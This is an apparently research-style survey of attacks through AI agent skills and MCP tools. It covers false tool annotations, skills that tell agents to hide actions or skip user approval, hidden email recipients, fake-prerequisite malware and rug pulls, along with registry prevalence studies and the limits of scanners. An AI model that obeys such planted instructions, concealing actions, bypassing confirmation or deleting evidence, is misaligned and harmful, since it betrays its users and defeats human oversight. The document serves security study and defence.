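An extension can also influence the program around the model. MCP lets a server attach labels, called annotations, to its tools. Four of them describe how a tool behaves, and a client may use them to decide whether to ask the user before a call. In a post of 16 March, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers give the defaults and an example of what a client might do with each label:

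| Label | Meaning | Assumed if missing | Possible client behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something | Yes | Show a warning |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call does no further harm | No | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside parties | Yes | Check its output for untrusted content |

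The server's author writes the labels, so an attacker can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. A client that relies on the label may then run the tool without the user's approval. This can happen even if the model's judgement isn't wrong, because the false label removes the human check that might have caught a mistake.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers considered a stricter approach. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it could not trust, and another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The specification instead calls annotations hints and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

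The maintainers report that, in practice, most clients treat every installed server as trusted. The rule then protects users very little. Once a user installs an attacker's server, its labels count as trusted, even though the user may have decided to install it based on the attacker's own description.

An accurate read-only label can also mislead, because it indicates only that a tool changes nothing. A tool that looks up suppliers on an outside server fits that label, but every lookup sends data to the server. In Microsoft's scenario involving a tool that checks bank details, the agent attached a summary of unpaid invoices to such a query. The tool could have carried an accurate read-only label throughout, and a client that skipped confirmation for read-only tools would have let the query through.

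The open-world label should alert a client to this risk, but the maintainers note that no label on a single tool can show what it makes possible when combined with others. For example, a tool for searching email is more dangerous in a session that also has a way to send data out. The maintainers recommend using labels from untrusted servers only for information and enforcing safety through network controls or isolation.

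### Weakening human approval

Human approval helps only if someone is asked and has enough information to answer. An attacker can interfere with both. Text in a skill might claim that the head of finance has already approved the new account, so the agent may see no reason to ask the clerk. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, has a test category in which the attacker invents a record of several reviews to get past a confirmation check. The agent sees the invented reviews as text in its context window, where genuine approvals may look much the same.

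In another of the benchmark's categories, a skill includes an extra rule that the agent is told not to reveal to the user. The skill also instructs the agent to present anything it does under that rule as part of the normal workflow. If the agent complies, its request for permission may mention only a routine step and its final report may omit the action, so the user may not know there is anything to object to.

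Real skills can contain hidden instructions too. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) include them among the attack patterns they looked for in public registries. They also note that an installed skill typically gets the user's full local privileges with little further confirmation, so an attacker may have few approvals to weaken.

The user may see no sign of trouble in the result either. In Ning and colleagues' single-session tests, the agent also completed the user's task in 48.1% of successful attacks, averaged over six models. One attack type, in which the agent removed or altered evidence of earlier malicious activity, had the highest or second-highest success rate of the twelve types on every model, from 46.6% on Opus 4.7 to 95.9% on GPT-5.5. This is possibly because deleting logs resembles routine cleanup, whereas sending data to an outside address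 is easier to recognise as a risk.

Experiments that count a question to the user as a successful defence can make agents look safer than they are. Wang and colleagues did this in their OpenClaw tests, where an attack succeeded only if the agent acted without confirmation. In use, the chance of harm also depends on the answer:

P(harm) = P(acts without asking) + P(asks) × P(user approves)

Suppose an agent acts without asking in 35% of cases, asks in 40% and refuses in the rest. If users approve half of the requests, the harmful action happens in 55% of cases. A skill that describes the action as a routine backup can raise the share of cases where the agent acts without asking, the share where it asks, and the share of requests that users approve, since it may persuade the user as well as the agent.

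Users are often poorly placed to judge whether an action is safe. VentureBeat describes a test of Cowork, a product that gives Claude access to a folder on the user's computer. The security company PromptArmor put a file disguised as a harmless skill into a folder of confidential documents, and the agent sent private data out through an Anthropic web address that the product allowed. The attack worked on both Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5. After reviewing Cowork, Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote that it was unfair to tell non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions.

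## What has been found in public registries

Researchers built most of the attacks described so far in order to measure them. The risk to a firm that picks an invoice skill from a public registry depends on what registries contain. Published figures range from well under 1% of skills to more than a third, mainly because the studies counted different things.

A skill has a weakness if someone could exploit it, even when its author meant no harm. A scanner flags a skill when its files match a pattern associated with attacks. A skill is confirmed malicious when people have examined it and concluded that its author intended harm. News reports often present counts of skills with weaknesses, or of flagged skills, as counts of confirmed malicious ones.

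### Weaknesses, flags and confirmed cases

An early survey found at least one weakness in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, or about 8,100. Liu and colleagues point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that this survey could not separate malice from developers' mistakes, or show that the suspicious code ever ran. They designed their own study to do both:

1. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which mostly index public GitHub repositories.
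2. They searched every SKILL.md file and script for 14 patterns seen in earlier attacks, using a language model for instructions that fixed search rules would miss. This flagged 4,287 skills (4.4%).
3. They ran the flagged skills in isolated containers for up to 60 seconds, with fake credentials planted as bait. In 762 cases, the monitoring recorded something suspicious.
4. Two of the researchers reviewed those 762 and counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed. They confirmed 157.

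The confirmed skills make up 0.16% of the collection and 3.7% of the flagged skills. Most of the 605 that were flagged but not confirmed were harmless security tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

The researchers call their count of 157 a lower bound. They checked a tenth of the flagged but unconfirmed skills and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed, which would add about 78 to the total if the rest were similar. Another 93.2% contained "dormant triggers" that had not fired within 60 seconds. The paper doesn't establish how many of these triggers were harmful, and ordinary software also often contains code that runs only under certain conditions. If most of the skills with dormant triggers were malicious, the true total would be in the thousands.

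The security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills in early February, mostly or entirely from ClawHub. It found at least one security flaw in 1,467 (36.8%) and a critical one in 534 (13.4%). Human reviewers confirmed that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. The headline of Snyk's post nevertheless refers to "1467 Malicious Payloads" and to prompt injection in 36% of skills, but in the post's breakdown, the figure for prompt injection is 2.6% of ClawHub skills.

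Many of the 1,467 flaws are weak evidence of the author's intentions. The most common, found in 17.7% of ClawHub skills, was reading third-party content, which any skill that searches the web has to do. Another 8.7% had direct access to money, which a skill that pays invoices needs. In 10.9%, the files contained passwords or keys, some of them left there by accident.

| Source | Skills examined | With any weakness | Flagged as a likely attack | Confirmed malicious |
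|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early survey | 31,132 | 26.1% | – | – |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 36.8% | 13.4% (critical flaws) | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | – | 4.4% | 0.16% |

Snyk had about seven critical flags for every confirmed case, and Liu and colleagues had 27. Some of this gap is unavoidable when malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 4% of the others. It will flag 144 malicious skills and about 3,990 harmless ones, so only 3.5% of its flags will be correct. Counting every flagged skill as malicious would give almost 26 times the true number.

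The confirmed rates also differ by a factor of about 12, probably more because of where and when the researchers looked than because of how strictly they judged. Snyk's scan took place during a malware campaign on ClawHub, where anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish. Neither rate applies to registries today. SkillsMP alone now lists over 1.6 million skills, according to Guo and colleagues.

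The security company ESET reported a larger count, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). ESET analysed nearly 900,000 skills and classed more than 25,000 as suspicious and over 3,000 as malicious. Between March and May, the malicious total rose from about 600 to over 3,000, but the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3% because the number of skills scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The summary doesn't explain how ESET decided that a skill was malicious, so the 3,000 are best treated as flagged rather than confirmed.

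### ClawHavoc and its disputed size

The best-known campaign, ClawHavoc, hit ClawHub in early 2026. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reports that one account, hightower6eu, published skills for tasks such as tracking cryptocurrency, following share prices and analysing social media. Each skill told the user to download and run a program from an untrusted source as part of the setup. The package for one of them, "Yahoo Finance", contained almost no code of its own. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that the programs downloaded on Macs included Atomic Stealer, a well-known trojan.

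Estimates of the campaign's size vary widely:

- Snyk credits OpenSourceMalware with the first report of a coordinated campaign, which covered just over 30 skills.
- VirusTotal counted 314 skills from hightower6eu by 2 February, all malicious, and noted that the number was still growing.
- A few days later, Punto Informatico's *OpenClaw collabora con VirusTotal per la sicurezza* put the number of infected OpenClaw skills at over 400.
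- The security company Antiy later documented 1,184, according to Guo and colleagues.

These figures can all be correct because they measure different things. VirusTotal's 314 covers one account at an early date. The figure of 400 covers infected skills in general, and Antiy's covers a whole coordinated campaign as it appeared later. Totals also depend on how duplicates are counted. Snyk counts a malicious skill again whenever someone republishes it under a new name or account, which it saw attackers do, so an attacker with a script can raise the total without creating a new attack. Snyk attributes more than 40 skills, all built on the same pattern, to another account, zaycv.

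Snyk and Antiy published counts without the underlying samples, so nobody outside these companies can compare their lists to see whether they overlap. Later figures have the same problem. In November, Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reported a count by the security company Acronis, but others may have already counted some or all of those skills in February.

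Each malicious skill in a registry is another chance for a user to install the wrong one, but the number of publishers is more useful for studying attackers, and it is much smaller. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from 50 ClawHub accounts, two of which had published 569 (81%). Liu and colleagues found a similar concentration in different registries, where a single publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills. It had impersonated 85 brands using one template, in which 26 lines never changed. Those lines assured users that their credentials would never leave their machine, while the setup step installed a script from the attacker's server.

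ClawHub responded to the February campaign by having VirusTotal scan every skill on publication and again each day. The Decoder reports that ClawHub blocks skills flagged as malicious and puts a warning on suspicious ones.

### Clones that turn malicious later

An attacker can also copy a skill that people already want. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described a campaign discovered by Zenity Labs, a security research group. The attackers published clones of existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. Invariant Labs described the same tactic, a "rug pull", for tool servers. A user who read a clone carefully when installing it would have found nothing wrong.

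One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but this is not a count of victims. One person may install a skill on several machines or reinstall it after an update, automated systems also install software, and the total for a family includes the installs of all its variants. Some users would also have installed a clone while it was still harmless, and would have received the malicious version only if they updated. The figure is more useful as a measure of how popular the clones looked. Registries such as ClawHub use downloads in ranking, so a clone that collects them while harmless will be easier to find once it becomes malicious.

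A similar campaign, called TrojanPony, began in July. The security company AIR Security found that the campaign's operators had copied popular skills for Claude Code and labelled the copies as improved versions. According to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, the copies did most of what users expected, but they also started a genuine, digitally signed update program that loaded a malicious file placed beside it. This put a password stealer on the user's Windows computer.

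By 26 November, AIR Security had counted 487 affected repositories. IT之家's *速查：专盯 AI Skills 的新型攻击肆虐网络，超 480 个开源仓库沦陷* reports that 413 were surviving forks of malicious skills, 51 offered a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, 20 belonged to a legitimate developer whose account the attackers had compromised, and three were fraudulent desktop apps. A fork is a copy of a repository that anyone can make, so the 413 forks show how far the malicious files had spread. The attackers may have written far fewer skills themselves.

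Liu and colleagues describe an even closer clone. It copies a legitimate PowerPoint skill almost exactly but adds three lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploads the user's files. They treat it as a trojan found in the wild, but it may well be a researcher's test file. It closely resembles the PowerPoint demonstration that Schmotz and colleagues published in October 2025, and the registry lists it as "Full Upload Injected PPTX", a name an attacker would be unlikely to choose. The registry indexes public GitHub repositories automatically, so it could have picked up a test file. If so, the skill could still harm someone who installed it, but it isn't evidence of what criminals are doing.

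### Instructions that deliver ordinary malware

Guo and colleagues' collection of 703 skills gives the most detailed picture of how known malicious skills work. In 607 of them (86.3%), the malware was disguised as a prerequisite. These skills appear to do something useful, such as managing a Google account, but instruct the user or agent to first install another program, often named "openclaw-agent" or something similar. About a third of the 703 skills (247) targeted cryptocurrency users, and most of those came from a single account.

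This kind of attack needs the text to get the program run. The text replaces the phishing email that would once have persuaded a person to run the same file, and it may now have to persuade only an agent. Once the program is running, the harm no longer depends on what the agent reads or decides. A password stealer installed this way works like any other, and antivirus software on the user's machine may catch it.

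The most quoted figure from Liu and colleagues is that 84.2% of the "vulnerabilities" they recorded in 157 malicious skills (532 of 632) were in SKILL.md files. Only 8.5% were in executable code. They use "vulnerability" to mean an individual use of an attack technique, not an accidental weakness. The 84.2% describes where the malicious content was, and doesn't show how many of the attacks worked by manipulating the agent, because a Markdown file can contain a command to download and run a script as well as advice.

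The paper also classifies the findings by technique. Only 209 (33.1%) fall under its four instruction-level techniques: overriding instructions, hiding them, leaking the agent's context and manipulating its behaviour. Even if all 209 were in SKILL.md, at least 323 of the 532 findings there (61%) would fall under other techniques. The most common technique was running a script from a remote server, which accounted for 159 findings.

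Snyk reports that 91% of its 76 confirmed malicious skills used prompt injection, whereas Guo and colleagues describe it as nearly absent from theirs, although both studied ClawHub in roughly the same period. They appear to define prompt injection differently. Snyk counts any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose, and in its published example of a scan it applies the label to a fake prerequisite. Guo and colleagues mostly count such skills as malware delivery, although earlier in their paper they too use a fake prerequisite to illustrate prompt injection. All 76 skills in Snyk's set also contained malicious code or commands.

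### Skills told to keep secrets

A smaller number of skills try to turn the agent against its user. Liu and colleagues took their title from one of these, an email skill that tells the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of outgoing messages. The skill forbids the agent to ask the user's permission or mention the extra address. This part of the attack needs no script or download, because the agent sends the mail with a tool it is supposed to use. It is the closest real counterpart to the invoice skill that sends payment confirmations to a stranger. Unlike the invoice skill, however, it openly orders the agent to keep quiet, which a careful reader would notice.

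The researchers found 20 secrecy instructions of this general kind in the 157 skills, along with 12 instructions that told the agent to act without consulting anyone. A skill called Slack Bridge bans the tool that Claude Code uses to ask its user questions. Another, AI Truthfulness Enforcer, is presented as a safety feature that nothing can bypass. A user might install it out of worry about unreliable answers.

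Liu and colleagues divide most of the malicious skills into "Data Thieves", which run remote scripts, and "Agent Hijackers", which override the agent's instructions. They count 110 Data Thieves, 16 Agent Hijackers and 8 skills that do both. They regard the two as separate strategies because only 7% of the skills that ran remote scripts also overrode instructions, compared with 41% of the skills that did not run them.

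Much of that gap may be due to one publisher, whose brand-impersonation template accounts for 83 of the skills that ran remote scripts. If none of those 83 overrode instructions, leaving them out would raise the share that did from 7% to 23% (8 of 35). With so few skills, the remaining gap between 23% and 41% could plausibly be due to chance. The evidence for two distinct kinds of attacker is therefore weaker than the paper suggests, though the 16 hijackers are still real cases.

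### How much evidence there is of attacks by text alone

Guo and colleagues found that only 12 of 703 skills (1.7%) targeted the agent itself: five redirected its goals, three overrode its instructions, two changed its role, one tried to switch off its safety rules and one manipulated the content of its answers. Some of these skills also rely on code. One example in the paper, project-init, uses a setup script to make every later session fetch and run the attacker's code. The two skills that rewrite the agent's purpose use a helper script, and a supposed mobile app builder directs the agent to run commands.

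The 16 hijackers in the other study are a somewhat better source of cases, since by definition they didn't run remote scripts. But two of them read stored credentials, and the paper doesn't report how many of the rest relied on the agent's own tools throughout, as the email skill does. If all 16 worked by text alone, they would be about one in 6,000 of the skills collected.

One of VirusTotal's February cases, the wake-up skill, depends heavily on text. It fetches new instructions from a server and directs the agent to recruit other agents, and the server records each "infection" and who referred it. VirusTotal calls this a "semantic worm" but does not say how many agents were recruited.

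ESET's *security in ai agent platforms* reports more gradual manipulation, in which skills "nudge" an agent's behaviour over several interactions before revealing a hidden objective. That would be important evidence of attacks that work through the agent's judgement, but ESET does not say how many such skills it found. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) followed an analysis of 35,878 submitted skills. This total counts all the skills examined, not just those found malicious. A hidden instruction also does not prove that an attack works by text alone, because the hidden line may point to another download.

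The documented cases amount to a few dozen skills at most. One probable reason is that attackers have had little reason to use text-only attacks. An attacker who can get a user or agent to install a program gains direct control of the machine, without depending on how a particular model interprets a sentence. Text-only attacks may become more attractive if registries get better at blocking downloads.

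The other explanation is that researchers have mostly used search methods that would miss text-only attacks. Guo and colleagues started from public reports of malicious skills and then searched for more by the same accounts. This is a sensible way to find malware, but it favors the kinds of attack already reported, so 1.7% is not an estimate of how common text-only attacks are. Liu and colleagues started from a broad collection but sent a skill to human review only if it leaked the planted credentials, made unexpected network connections, ran disguised code or raised its own privileges. A skill that made an agent prefer one payment service, or omit a changed account number from a report, would do none of these things.

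Their study also excluded MCP servers, so it provides no rate for poisoned tool descriptions. Finding attacks that work by text alone would require running each extension with and without the suspect text. Neither team did this, and it would be expensive for thousands of skills.

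## Why package scanning does not detect these attacks

Most tools that registries and companies use to check extensions come from conventional software security, where the harmful part of a package is code. These tools can find a password stealer in a skill's folder but are much less likely to find a harmful sentence in its SKILL.md. For some sentences, no check of the package alone can determine whether they are harmful.

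### What conventional checks examine

A known-file check computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's bytes, and looks it up in a database of files that analysts have already judged. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, so the lookup finds only exact copies. But the check is fast and doesn't require uploading the file. VirusTotal (2026) made it the default for instruction files such as SKILL.md and AGENTS.md in VT-sentinel, its plugin for OpenClaw, to avoid uploading users' private prompts.

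A malware signature is a pattern that analysts have found in known malware, such as a distinctive sequence of bytes. Unlike a hash, it can match a new variant of that malware. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, reports that VirusTotal runs files through about 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses and domains.

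A vulnerability check looks for published flaws in the versions of the software libraries that a package depends on. NVIDIA's open-source skill scanner, SkillSpector, does this with a single query to a public database (Help Net Security, *SkillSpector*, 2026). The libraries' developers usually introduce such flaws by accident.

Static analysis examines a package's files without running them. SkillSpector parses scripts and looks for risky operations, such as starting another program. It also uses taint tracking, which follows data from a sensitive source, such as a credentials file, to a place where the data could leave the machine, such as a network request. Other rules search for suspicious text. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes a skill scanner built from an initial set of 115,209 general-purpose detection rules, in which a match is treated only as evidence for further analysis.

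A sandboxed install puts the package on an isolated machine and records which files change, which programs start and which network connections they open. This can expose code that static analysis could not interpret, provided the code runs during the test.

### One sentence through five checks

In the invoice example, the skill's author added a request to send a copy of every payment confirmation to the records address. Suppose the author registered that address's domain last week and the skill contains no scripts.

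1. **Known-file hash:** The file is new, so its hash is not in the database.
2. **Malware signatures:** The sentence contains nothing from known malware, and the domain is too new to have a bad reputation.
3. **Known vulnerabilities:** The skill uses no software libraries, so there is nothing to look up.
4. **Static analysis:** There is no code to parse and no data flow to follow. A text rule could flag any request to send financial data, but it would also flag many honest skills. When Koc and colleagues ran a broad keyword search over 67,453 ClawHub skills, 79.8% mentioned handling sensitive data or operations close to exfiltration.
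5. **Sandboxed install:** Installing the skill only copies a folder. No program starts and nothing connects to the network.

None of these results is a malfunction. The file really isn't known malware, has no vulnerable libraries and does nothing when installed.

### Prose that acts only through a model

An analyser can often work out from a script alone that it will delete a file or send a key, because each command in a programming language has a defined effect. A sentence in a skill does something only when a model reads it and calls a tool, so the text alone does not fix its effect. An author can also phrase the same request in many ways.

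Taint tracking in particular fails to detect this attack. The model takes the payment confirmation from the firm's payment tool and sends it out through the firm's mail tool. The firm installed both tools separately from the skill, so an analyser that reads only the skill's folder finds neither the source of the data nor the tool that sends it out.

To see the harm in a sandbox, a tester would have to add an agent, a mailbox with invoices, a payment tool and a request to pay. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about scans of 145 skills. The scans did not run the skills, so they could not show whether an agent would choose a skill, interpret its output correctly or run into interference from another skill.

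Liu and colleagues recorded 84.2% of their findings in SKILL.md files and conclude that code-level analysis misses the main place attackers use. Such analysis can miss an attack even when the aim is to deliver ordinary malware. VirusTotal reports that no antivirus engine flagged the "Yahoo Finance" skill from the ClawHavoc campaign, although several flagged the program that the skill told Windows users to download. The invoice sentence doesn't involve a malicious program at any stage.

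OpenClaw acknowledged this limit when it adopted VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub in February 2026. ClawHub packs each skill into a ZIP file in a consistent way, looks up the file's hash in VirusTotal, and uploads the whole package if VirusTotal has no analysis on record. VirusTotal's Code Insight then uses a language model to review SKILL.md and any scripts it refers to, and ClawHub automatically approves skills that Code Insight classifies as benign. However, OpenClaw warned in its announcement that a malicious instruction in natural language "won't trigger a virus signature", and that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe.

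Code Insight goes further than the five conventional checks because its language model can analyze the instructions written for the agent. But like them, it evaluates the package without information about who will use it.

### The same text in different settings

Suppose an accountancy firm wrote the invoice skill for its clients, who have agreed that the firm will keep copies of their payment confirmations. The records address is the firm's archive, so for a client, the sentence describes a service it has paid for. But if the firm also publishes the skill in a public registry, an unrelated business may install it, and that business's agent will send its confirmations to strangers.

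Let P be the package, C the setting in which someone uses it, and M the model. The setting includes who the user is, what they have agreed to and which tools the agent has. A scanner computes a verdict v(P), which is 0 for safe and 1 for harmful. The actual harm is h(P, C, M), on the same scale. For the client and the unconnected business,

h(P, C_client, M) = 0 and h(P, C_other, M) = 1

The scanner gives both the same v(P), which is therefore wrong for one of them. Better rules or a more capable model cannot fix this, because the scanner does not receive C as input. The same problem arises with the inserted backup in SKILL-INJECT, which one policy permitted and another forbade.

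If a share p of a skill's installations are in settings where it is harmful, approving the skill is wrong for that share and blocking it is wrong for the remaining 1 − p. With p = 0.3, the best single verdict for all installations is approval, which is wrong for 30% of them.

This argument does not cover every attack. A password stealer harms nearly everyone who installs it, so p is close to 1 and a fixed verdict works well. p is also close to 1 for the original invoice skill, because almost nobody wants an attacker to have their payment records. A correct verdict exists for that skill, but it depends on who owns the address, which the package does not show.

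A scanner can partly avoid the problem by reporting what a skill does, such as that the invoice skill sends confirmations to a fixed outside address, and leaving the judgement to someone who knows the setting. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the registry's verdict was clean because the skill openly discloses what it does. They argue that trust in a skill depends on how its declared purpose relates to the authority it requests and the setting where the agent operates.

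Some warnings in the study's data are also weak evidence of intent. SkillSpector warned of data exfiltration in 1,196 skills that the registry judged clean and 996 that it judged suspicious. That is 2.9% of the clean skills and 3.9% of the suspicious ones, a small difference. The study describes the warning as slightly more common among clean skills, but this is true only of the raw counts, because there were many more clean skills.

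Information from outside the package can change whether a skill looks suspicious. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, used a language model to compare 2,887 flagged skills with the GitHub repositories that contained them. Two scanners had flagged all of these skills, but only 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious after the comparison. This suggests that scanners flag many legitimate skills when they examine the package alone.

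The repository check doesn't show that the other 2,872 skills are safe. A malicious skill would have passed if its repository looked ordinary, and the attacker may have written the repository too. Two reviewers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged them all benign, but if 10% of the repositories were malicious, a sample of 18 would still contain no malicious ones about 15% of the time. The repository also contains no information about the user's own setting.

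Harm also depends on the model. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji et al., 2026) ran malicious skills in a sandbox that contained fake credentials with a hidden marker. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked the marker in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236, though the comparison is rough because the two models received different sets of skills. A skill that does nothing harmful with one agent may still leak credentials with another, and a registry usually doesn't know which models its users run.

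### Text that changes after approval

A scan covers only the text that a skill contains at the time of the scan. A skill's author can change that text later through an update, as the attackers did in the clone campaign that TechRadar described, and an agent that runs after the update uses the new text.

Someone other than the author may also be able to change a skill. ClawHub distributes its own copies, but skills.sh downloads skills directly from GitHub. If a developer renames their GitHub account, another person can sometimes register the old name and recreate the repository there. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills that pointed to seven repositories vulnerable to this kind of takeover. The affected skills on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, but one had 2,032. The researchers reserved the account names so that nobody could exploit them.

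A tool server can carry out a rug pull, changing a tool's definition after the user has approved it, without releasing a new package. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for protecting tool definitions, explains that clients typically do not fetch and check an approved tool's full definition again before each call. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, current clients do not alert users when a definition changes.

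The MCP registry doesn't fill this gap. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared 37,160 pairs of consecutive versions from 8,900 servers. The comparison covered server descriptions, package names and network addresses, but not tool definitions, because the registry doesn't keep versions of them.

A client could store the approved definition and compare it with the current one, but this would show only that something had changed. Ordinary changes are common. In the servers studied for *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1% by the latest versions. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a lower figure from a study by Bharti, in which the descriptions of 8.6% of 19,099 servers changed over 88.6 days. The two figures probably measure different things, since the registry's description covers the whole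 server. If users had to approve every change to a tool, most requests would probably be harmless, and users might stop reading them.

### The AIR experiment

The agent may also follow instructions on a web page that is not part of the package. The security firm AIR, which later tracked the TrojanPony campaign, tested this with a skill of its own and published the results in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) describes the experiment:

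1. AIR built a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to create a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. For the setup, the skill referred the agent to documentation at a domain that AIR controlled. The link at first led to the genuine Stitch documentation.
2. AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository on GitHub with about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR also ran an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.
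3. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those connected to skills.sh, marked the skill as safe.
4. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page instructed the agent to download and run a script.
5. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

The attack did not require any change to the skill's own files, so a registry that scanned the package every day, as ClawHub does, could have approved it each time while the linked page changed.

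Reading the skill carefully would probably not have revealed the attack. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the file, which was still on GitHub in September, and found no malicious line. The skill told the agent to treat the linked documentation as authoritative, install the tool if it was missing and not bother the user with the technical details. Hoppe notes that an honest author would write the same instructions for a new and changing tool. Only the address was wrong, and a reader would have noticed only if they knew where Google hosts Stitch.

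AIR says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) presents the number as the company's claim. AIR had a commercial interest in the result because it was launching a marketplace for vetted skills. In September it announced $50 million in funding for a firewall for AI agents, according to *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026).

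Others were able to confirm the method. Hoppe found the skill file, the request to add it to the marketplace and the maintainers' review on GitHub. The Hacker News notes that the named scanners examine only the submitted package, and that others have independently shown that scanners miss what is behind external links. Three weeks earlier, the security firm Trail of Bits had also got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh.

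AIR (2026) also claims that more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million installations, rely on untrusted external sources of instructions, but it doesn't define "untrusted" in its press release. Links to outside documentation are normal in software, so this figure is at most a count of the add-ons that someone could misuse in this way, not of those that are malicious.

### Which attacks static rules find

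Many harmful skills are easier to detect than the invoice skill or AIR's. Known malicious skills often contain a command to download and run a program, or a link to a suspicious site, and a rule can match either. Liu and colleagues also recommend searching the text for threats about violating the skill's rules, orders to hide something from the user, and orders not to ask for permission, all of which appear in the malicious skills they confirmed.

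Conventional scanners can also catch malware that comes with a skill. ClawHub's automated review classified 206 of the 67,453 skills in Koc and colleagues' data as malicious, and VirusTotal had flagged 150 of those (72.8%). That percentage overstates VirusTotal's independent success, because the language model that made the final classification received VirusTotal's results as an input. Fifty of the 206 had no flag from VirusTotal, static analysis or SkillSpector.

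Static analysers sometimes score very well on their developers' own tests. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that an analyser called SkillFortify achieved an F1 score of 96.15% with no false alarms on a benchmark from the same project. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of malicious skills found, so with every flag correct, this score means SkillFortify found about 93% of the malicious skills. It found none of the attacks based on dependency confusion, in which an attacker gets a system to install the wrong package, because detecting these requires a list of known packages. Holzbauer and colleagues looked for the benchmark data but could not find it.

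SkillsMetric gives a more detailed picture of which attacks static rules miss. Chen and colleagues tested a five-stage analyser on 2,000 benign skills and 266 malicious ones covering 16 attack types. They made 199 of the malicious samples by inserting attacks into real skills and wrote the rest themselves. The analyser calculates a risk score from 0 to 100:

S = 0.15s₁ + 0.20s₂ + 0.30s₃ + 0.15s₄ + 0.10s₅ + bonus

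The terms s₁ to s₅ are the scores for dangerous keywords and commands, statistically unusual data, suspicious data flows, unusual combinations of software libraries, and code that does not match the skill's declared abilities. The bonus adds 5 or 10 points when several stages find something. The analyser flags a skill at 25 points.

At that threshold, it caught 166 of the 266 malicious skills (62.4%) and wrongly flagged about 96 of the 2,000 benign ones. The table shows the 12 attack types with at least nine samples. The other four types had two to six each.

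| Attack type | Samples | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 28 | 92.9% |
| Payload hidden inside other data | 28 | 92.9% |
| Payload hidden with RSA encryption | 28 | 89.3% |
| Dangerous command in plain text | 29 | 82.8% |
| Payload disguised with XOR encoding | 19 | 68.4% |
| Persistent backdoor | 11 | 63.6% |
| Other encoded payload | 29 | 44.8% |
| Running a binary program | 19 | 42.1% |
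| Prompt injection | 12 | 41.7% |
| Running a remote script | 29 | 27.6% |
| Changing the system environment | 9 | 22.2% |
| Destroying files on the user's machine | 11 | 0.0% |

The analyser did best on attacks that leave traces in code or data, such as a path from a credentials file to the network. A payload hidden in other data can look harmless to a person, but it changes the file's statistics.

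The scanner detected 5 of the 12 prompt injections, and Chen and colleagues report that those five contained blocks of code. Plain prose earns points for little except keywords, which can add at most 15 of the 25 points needed for a flag. The 41.7% detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well the scanner detects attacks like the invoice sentence. The rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 12 samples, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 68%.

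The problem of context also affects code. Scanning detected none of the attacks that destroyed files, which used standard commands for deleting files and changing permissions. Legitimate cleanup scripts use the same commands, and whether a deletion is harmful depends on which folder it removes and whether the user still needs it.

The low detection rate for remote scripts may matter most for registries today, because remote scripts were the most common technique in the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. A stricter rule against downloading and running scripts would probably catch more of these skills, but it would also flag legitimate skills that install software this way.

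Chen and colleagues also scored the SKILL.md files, but not the scripts, of 138,133 real skills and flagged 2,414 (1.75%). They reviewed the highest-scoring skills by hand, and most were legitimate security tools, as in Liu and colleagues' study. These tools scored high because they contain many of the same commands as malicious skills.

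## What scanners built for agent extensions detect

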